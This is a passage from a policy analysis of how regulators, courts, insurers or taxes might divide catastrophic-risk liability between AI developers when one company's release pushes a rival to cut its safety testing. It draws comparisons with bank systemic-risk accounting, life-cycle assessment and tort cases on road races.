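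The rules also create different incentives. Suppose a catastrophe would cost the public $100 billion, so that each percentage point of risk represents $1 billion of expected harm. The table shows, in billions of dollars, how much each company would save by being more careful and how much harm that would prevent.

| Rule | A pays | B pays | A saves by not releasing | B saves by keeping its tests |
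|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own-model | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Trigger | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Removal | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Shapley | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected harm prevented | | | 2 | 1 |

Only the removal rule makes both companies face the full harm from their decisions. Suppose B would earn an extra $700 million by rushing. Under the own-model and removal rules, B would not rush, because rushing would cost it $1 billion. Under the Shapley value, B would pay only $500 million more and would rush. Under the trigger rule, B would rush for any gain.

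Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, found a similar conflict for agents that fall short of a shared goal. A removal rule never blames an agent more for improving the group's result, but it can assign more blame than the total. The Shapley value always assigns exactly the total, but it sometimes blames an agent more after the agent improves. Their method avoids both problems by leaving some of the blame unassigned. These results apply only loosely to AI companies, which are rivals, but a regulator faces the same choice between making charges add up to the total and rewarding developers for taking care.

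A consistent regulator would also have to give A credit when its conduct made B safer. If A's careful testing led B to test for sixteen weeks and this halved B's risk, the total would be 1.5 points. The removal rule would charge each company for 0.5 points and the Shapley value for 0.75, so under either rule A would pay for less than the full point of risk its own model poses.

### How bank regulators divide joint risk

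Bank regulators care about the whole financial system, but they must set requirements for individual banks. *The systemic importance of financial institutions* (Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2009) proposes using the Shapley value to divide the risk to the system among banks. It argues that removing one bank from the full system shows only part of how that bank affects the others.

Their longer paper, *Attributing systemic risk to individual institutions* (2010), separates a bank's contribution to systemic risk from its participation in a crisis. Participation is the share of losses in a crisis that the bank itself is expected to produce. In one invented system of five large and five small banks, the loss used to measure systemic risk is the failure of exactly two large banks. The small banks' participation share is therefore zero, but their Shapley share is 34 percent because the measured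 risk would be only half as large without them. If the banks' failures are more closely linked, the loss becomes the failure of four small banks. The small banks' participation share then rises to 100 percent, while their Shapley share falls to 28 percent.

Tarashev and colleagues recommend the participation approach for setting fair insurance premiums and the contribution approach for rules meant to limit systemic risk. For A and B, the participation approach corresponds to the own-model rule.

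Loans between banks are a closer parallel to the race effect. If bank B lends to bank A and A fails, B may fail too. Drehmann and Tarashev (2011), in *Measuring the systemic importance of interconnected banks*, found that the participation method charges the added risk to the lender, which bears the loss, while their version of the Shapley value splits it equally between lender and borrower. In one example, a bank at the center of the network borrows from four others, so its failure can cause theirs but not the reverse. The participation method rates this bank as slightly less important than each lender (0.64 against 0.66 percent of the system's size), while the Shapley value rates it as over 60 percent more important (0.90 against 0.56 percent).

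The comparison supports charging A something, because the own-model rule would miss A's effect on B just as the participation method misses the borrower's effect on its lenders. But a lender can't choose whether a borrower's default will hurt it, whereas B's managers choose how long to test. The equal split also doesn't depend on fault, so A would pay for 1.5 points whether it had tried to make B rush or had never heard of B.

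One objection to averaging over every order is that events happened in only one. *Using Shapley's asymmetric power index to measure banks' contributions to systemic risk* (Garratt, Webber and Willison) uses a generalized Shapley value in which order matters. For A and B, though, the true order is unclear. A released its model first, so B would come second and be charged for 2 points. But B had already planned eight weeks of testing when A's release changed the plan. If B's plan counts as the first event, A would come second and be charged for the 2 points instead.

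### Whose share it is and what would change

Environmental accountants have argued since the 1990s about a similar choice. A life-cycle assessment estimates the environmental harm from a product, from its raw materials to its disposal. According to *Attributional and Consequential Life Cycle Assessment* (Ekvall, 2020), an attributional assessment estimates what share of the world's environmental harm belongs to the product, while a consequential assessment estimates how making and using the product changes the world's total. *Market information in life cycle assessment* phrases the attributional question about past actions as "Who shall we blame for the way things are?"

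Consequential figures generally don't add up to the total. *Coupling attributional and consequential life cycle assessment* (Brander, Burrit and Christ, 2019) shows this with a market of 45 units. Cleaner producers are already working at full capacity, so any extra demand goes to the dirtiest one, which emits 10 kilograms of greenhouse gases per unit. The consequential figure for each unit is therefore 10 kilograms, or 450 kilograms for all 45. Actual emissions are 315 kilograms, because most units come from cleaner producers.

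The removal rule exceeds the total because it too measures what one change would do and then applies that measure to everybody. Brander and colleagues conclude that accountants need both kinds of assessment. Attributional figures show whether total emissions stay within a limit, and consequential figures show what a decision will do.

An AI regulator could likewise keep two records. One would list 1 point for A and 2 for B, which add up to the correct total. The other would record that A's release added 2 points and that B's decision to cut testing added 1. The figures in the second record shouldn't be added together, because both include B's extra point.

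Brander and colleagues also warn that holding a company responsible for every consequence of its actions sets no natural limit. The company would be responsible for everything it could have prevented, including harm by others. If A is responsible for B's haste, it's unclear why A wouldn't also be responsible for the haste of a chip supplier or of a government that B's release alarmed.

### Whether B alone is responsible

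The best argument for charging only B is that B chose to cut its testing. A didn't ask for the cut and couldn't forbid it. B's managers could have kept the eight weeks and accepted the lost sales. They also know far more about B's tests than A does, so a charge on B falls on the company best able to prevent the harm. And if A had to pay for whatever its rivals did to keep up, it would often have to pay more for releasing a better product.

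This argument strongly supports charging B in full, but it is weaker support for charging A nothing. If a host hands car keys to a guest who is obviously drunk, the guest is fully to blame for driving, and the host is to blame too. Shares of blame can therefore add up to more than 100 percent. Shares of compensation must still add up to 100 percent, since victims shouldn't collect twice for the same injury.

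Courts have applied tort law, the law of civil compensation for injuries, to literal races. In *Bierczynski v. Rogers* (1968), two teenagers in Delaware raced down a hill at more than twice the speed limit. One lost control and hit an oncoming car. The other, Bierczynski, stayed in his lane, stopped about 35 feet from the crash and hit nobody. The state's Supreme Court upheld the verdict against both drivers because everyone in a road race encourages the others' dangerous driving.

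In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station appealed a verdict that held it liable for a death in a race it hadn't taken part in. The station had offered cash to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers chased him at up to 80 miles an hour, and one of them forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The Supreme Court of California upheld the $300,000 verdict against the station and one of the teenagers. The other had settled before the trial. The listeners' carelessness didn't excuse the station, because its contest had foreseeably created the danger that they would drive carelessly. The disc jockey had noticed cars following him before, and the court considered this relevant even though there had been no earlier injuries.

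The station had objected that holding it liable would also make shops liable for customers who hurried to a sale. The court answered that such haste is only an incidental result of scarce goods, while the station had set out to create a chase. It also weighed the contest's danger against its usefulness and noted that the station could have entertained its listeners more safely.

An ordinary AI release looks more like the sale than the chase. Foreseeability alone would therefore probably not make A liable under the court's reasoning, and what A knew and intended would matter a good deal:

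- If B had publicly promised eight weeks of testing and had always kept such promises, A had little reason to expect the cut. B should pay for it alone.
- If B had cut its testing after each of A's last three releases, and A's managers knew this, they could foresee another cut. The case for charging A would then depend on whether it had a safer option, such as a two-week delay that would have cost it little and let B finish.
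- If A moved its release forward because a memo predicted that B would have to skip its tests, A set out to create the chase. Charging A for the extra point would then be fair, and B should still pay for its own decision.

AI executives have said publicly that competition pushes companies to take risks, so they can hardly claim they couldn't foresee companies rushing. But foreseeing that a particular company will drop a particular test is much harder. Both court cases also concern cars on public roads, where racing, unlike releasing a well-tested model, is careless in itself.

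### Liability, insurance and taxes

A court that assigns liability after an accident has to decide what caused it. In the illustration, B's risk rose from 1 to 2 percent, so there is an even chance that an accident with B's model would have happened anyway. Plaintiffs in American civil cases usually have to show that their explanation is more likely than not. They would narrowly fail here, unless they could prove that a cancelled test would have found the flaw. The case against A is weaker. If there is a 70 percent chance that A's release was the reason B cut testing, there is only a 35 percent chance that the release led to the accident.

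B may also be unable to pay for all the damage. If it has $20 billion and a catastrophe costs $100 billion, the extra percentage point of risk costs B $200 million in expected damages instead of $1 billion. Tan's advance deposits would help only as far as companies could afford them. Making A and B jointly liable would let victims collect from A as well and give A a reason to care how B tests. But A might then have to pay for accidents that B would have caused without any race.

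Insurance turns a possible loss into a regular premium, which an insurer can lower for companies that keep their tests. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurers reduce harm only if their monitoring and conditions outweigh the carelessness that coverage encourages. For AI, it favors a legal requirement that would lead a few major developers to form a specialized insurer for catastrophic risks, ideally one owned by its customers (a mutual). Its author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he may stand to benefit from the idea.

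If A and B had separate insurers, A's insurer would have no reason to care whether B rushed its release. A's fair premium would cover 1 point and B's would cover 2, as under the own-model rule. A single insurer would cover all 3 points and would lose money from the race whichever company had started it. It could refuse to cover B unless B tested for eight weeks, or offer A a discount for releasing later if the discount was smaller than the expected losses it prevented. If the insurer were a mutual, though, A and B would own it and might vote for lenient conditions, and antitrust authorities might object if it coordinated their release dates.

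Economists' standard remedy for harm to others is a Pigouvian tax, which equals the harm an activity causes. A would pay $2 billion for its release and B would pay $2 billion for its hurried one, as under the removal rule. The government could collect more than the expected harm because a tax doesn't have to match the victims' losses. But if the tax led B to keep its tests, A's release would add only 1 point, and A should owe only $1 billion. The regulator would therefore have to predict how B would respond to its tax before setting A's.

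B would still cut its tests and pay the additional $1 billion in tax if rushing would win it $1.2 billion of sales. If all of those sales came from A, the two companies together would gain nothing while the public bore the extra risk. A tax equal to the harm therefore doesn't always stop a race for customers. A legal minimum of eight weeks of testing would stop this race more reliably, if the regulator could tell useful tests from token ones.

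Kapelko (2026) proposes a voluntary version in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*. A regulator would help laboratories find partners with whom to share data or computing power. Such deals would speed up the race, so the regulator would charge a fee equal to the expected harm from the acceleration and spend it on alignment research. For example, if a deal brought deployment forward by two months, each month of acceleration raised the chance of a $100 billion disaster by half a percentage point, and there were no other effects, the fee would be $1 billion.

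The proposal works only if laboratories gain more from a deal than they pay and can't make the same deal more cheaply on their own. If a disaster would cost $10 trillion, a fee calculated the same way would be $100 billion, and few laboratories would accept it. Kapelko also shows that the scheme can fail if too much of the alignment research makes AI more capable. The fee covers only acceleration from these deals, so A would still pay nothing for a release that made B rush.

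### When the follower blames the leader

Charging A would fully excuse B only under the trigger rule, where B pays for 1 point whatever it does. The Shapley value excuses B from half of the extra point. B could exploit either rule by announcing that it will halve its testing whenever a rival releases a model. The threat would make A's releases more expensive, and B would pay little or nothing for following through. The competitor clauses that Williams and colleagues studied already let a company use a rival as its excuse, and a trigger rule would also make the rival pay for the added risk.

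The remedy is to charge B in full for its own models, whether or not A is also charged. In *Weirum*, the careless driver remained liable even though the station was liable too. But charging A could have a drawback, because the charge falls on whichever company leads. If A is careful and the charge persuades it to wait, a less careful company may release first and put the same pressure on B.

The charge on A also depends on whether its release caused B's cut, which A and B have every reason to dispute. B will say that the release forced the cut, and A will say that B had planned it all along. A regulator who thought B's version 60 percent likely could average the charges under the two versions, weighting each by its probability. Under the Shapley value, A would pay 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 1, or 1.3 points, and B would pay 1.7. Tarashev and colleagues recommend this kind of averaging when experts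 disagree about how risk spreads between banks. The charges still add up to 3 points, but if B had in fact planned the cut all along, A would be paying for 0.3 points that it didn't cause.

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a stricter standard, that uncertainty about what happened should never increase anyone's blame. They base it on the legal principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Applied to the Shapley value, this standard could mean charging each company the lowest amount that fits the evidence, which is 1 point for A and 1.5 for B. Half a point would be charged to neither company, and both would gain from keeping the evidence unclear.

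Longer chains make the problem worse. Suppose B's haste leads C to cut its own tests, adding another point of risk. A charge for direct effects would make A pay for B's extra point but not for C's. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) studies chains of cancelled contracts, where each cancellation forces the next. It finds that charging each party for the direct loss to its successor gives inadequate incentives, and that splitting the total loss equally along the chain generally does too.

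The rules it proposes instead need only the total loss along the chain, so a court could apply them without separating the harm done at each step or establishing who suffered it. They would not settle the dispute between A and B, because the court would first have to establish that B's decision was part of a chain that A had started.

The own-model rule is the only one of the four that works without an answer to that question. A regulator could apply it to every developer and add a charge on the leader only where documents showed that its managers expected a rival to drop tests and could reasonably have avoided it. The added charge would miss most race effects, and it would give managers a reason not to write their expectations down. But B would still pay the same charge for rushing its release, whether or not anyone could prove what A knew.
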